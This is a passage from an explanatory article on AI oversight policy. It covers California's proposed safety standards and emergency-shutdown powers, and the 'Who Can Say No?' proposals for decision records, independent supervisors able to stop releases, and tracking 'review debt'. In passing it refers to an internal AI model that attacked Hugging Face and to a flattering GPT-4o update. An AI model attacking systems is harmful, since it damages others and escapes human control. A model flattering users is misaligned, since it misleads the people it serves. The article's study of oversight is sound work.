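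Agreement on the problem hasn't led to a joint slowdown, and no company wants to stop alone. Amodei wrote that democracies feel they must stay ahead of China and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. A private deal between competitors to delay their products could also break competition law, so they might need government approval. Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

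Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that companies should concentrate on good engineering and let independent evaluators question them, as auditors examine their accounts. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use and would lose sales if AI development slowed. His proposal still has merit, because evaluators can find dangerous faults however fast a company develops AI, if the company gives them enough time and acts on what they find.

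### What California proposed in November

In September, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend stronger laws. On 18 November he released their report, written with advice from four outside experts. It recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the state adopted these recommendations, companies would have to meet safety standards that their executives hadn't written.

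Several of the recommendations address weaknesses in the present system:

| Present weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Companies choose and pay their auditors | The state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies |
| Redactions can hide the decisive evidence | Auditors should give regulators their findings without redactions |
| Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents | Shorten the limit to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident |
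| The state can't stop a dangerous model | Let officials order an emergency shutdown |

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

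The shutdown power would be useful in an emergency like the one in July, but it wouldn't affect most release decisions. If an executive cut a test from three weeks to one, officials could not point to an imminent catastrophe. The standards and compulsory testing would affect her much more, because an auditor could report the shortened test before the launch.

None of this binds anyone yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and any bill they pass will probably go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, because Newsom is about to leave office. Two bills introduced in Congress in July contain similar ideas and would give federal officials emergency powers over AI.

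### The proposals in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues published *Who Can Say No?* in October 2026, in response to the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. Under this definition, those people must also answer for failing to act.

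They ask companies to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can say so.

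The first proposed measure is a record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. It would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse it. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior employees could object safely. Every AI agent would also need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

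Such a record would have shown who at Microsoft approved the chatbot test in India and who at OpenAI decided to release the flattering update to GPT-4o.

The second measure would turn the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised into supervisors. Amodei cites bank supervision as his model, but bank supervisors don't depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay, and they can move from questions to warnings to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay supervisors from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. A supervisor, whom the chief executive could not dismiss, could stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents work outside a closed environment.

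Two of those three powers would apply before a public release, so they would cover the kind of internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

Under the third measure, a company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. The company would also announce in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. Suppose it finishes a new model every four months and the outside team needs six months to review each one. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over into the next model "review debt". They warn that the times don't measure safety, since a short review can be better than a long one.

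For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that a company publish its decision records, its two times and its rule for the next step, which it could do without anyone's permission. Giving an outsider the power to stop a project would require a contract, and they expect lasting supervision to require a law.

### How well do the proposals stand up?

Nobody has tried the three measures together at an AI company, so the case for them rests on reasoning and comparison. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older safeguards, from referees to bank supervisors, but describe them as illustrations, not evidence that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

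Cost is a reasonable objection. A supervisory team that costs $10 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that several companies could share supervisors and that less capable models could face lighter rules, but they accept that large developers would keep an advantage.

They also argue that openness could pay for itself, because a hospital or bank will prefer a supplier that can show who checked its model. This is plausible for large customers that have to justify their purchases to a regulator, but less likely for someone choosing a meal-planning app. They also acknowledge that if customers don't ask who checked a model, the first company to publish bears the cost and gets little in return.

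Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed record of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker, and a list of who can stop a release would show outsiders whom to pressure. Under the proposal, only the supervisor would see the evidence, and the company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the public. That is better than an unexplained redaction, but the public would have to trust the supervisor's judgment.

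That trust could be misplaced if the supervisor became too close to the company. Shared funding removes the most obvious pressure, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company. But few people can understand the most advanced models, and many of these people have worked for a developer or will. A supervisor may also have strong powers and not use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

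Naming the decision-maker could also backfire, because executives who expect blame for every bad outcome may choose the option that is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can keep death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge executives on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on whether the release turned out well. This standard is fairer, but it could also reward executives who answer warnings carefully in writing and then don't act on them.

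Competition from companies that haven't signed the agreement is the most serious difficulty. A developer ordered to stop could leave the agreement or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the power to stop take effect only after a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to join isn't put at a disadvantage for its caution. But each company can then wait for the others to sign, and the calls for a slowdown ran into the same problem.

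A law can force companies to take part, but only within its jurisdiction. The EU's law covers every developer that wants European customers, so it has more influence over American companies than a voluntary contract would. It has much less influence over developers that don't sell in Europe, or over models whose weights are already public.
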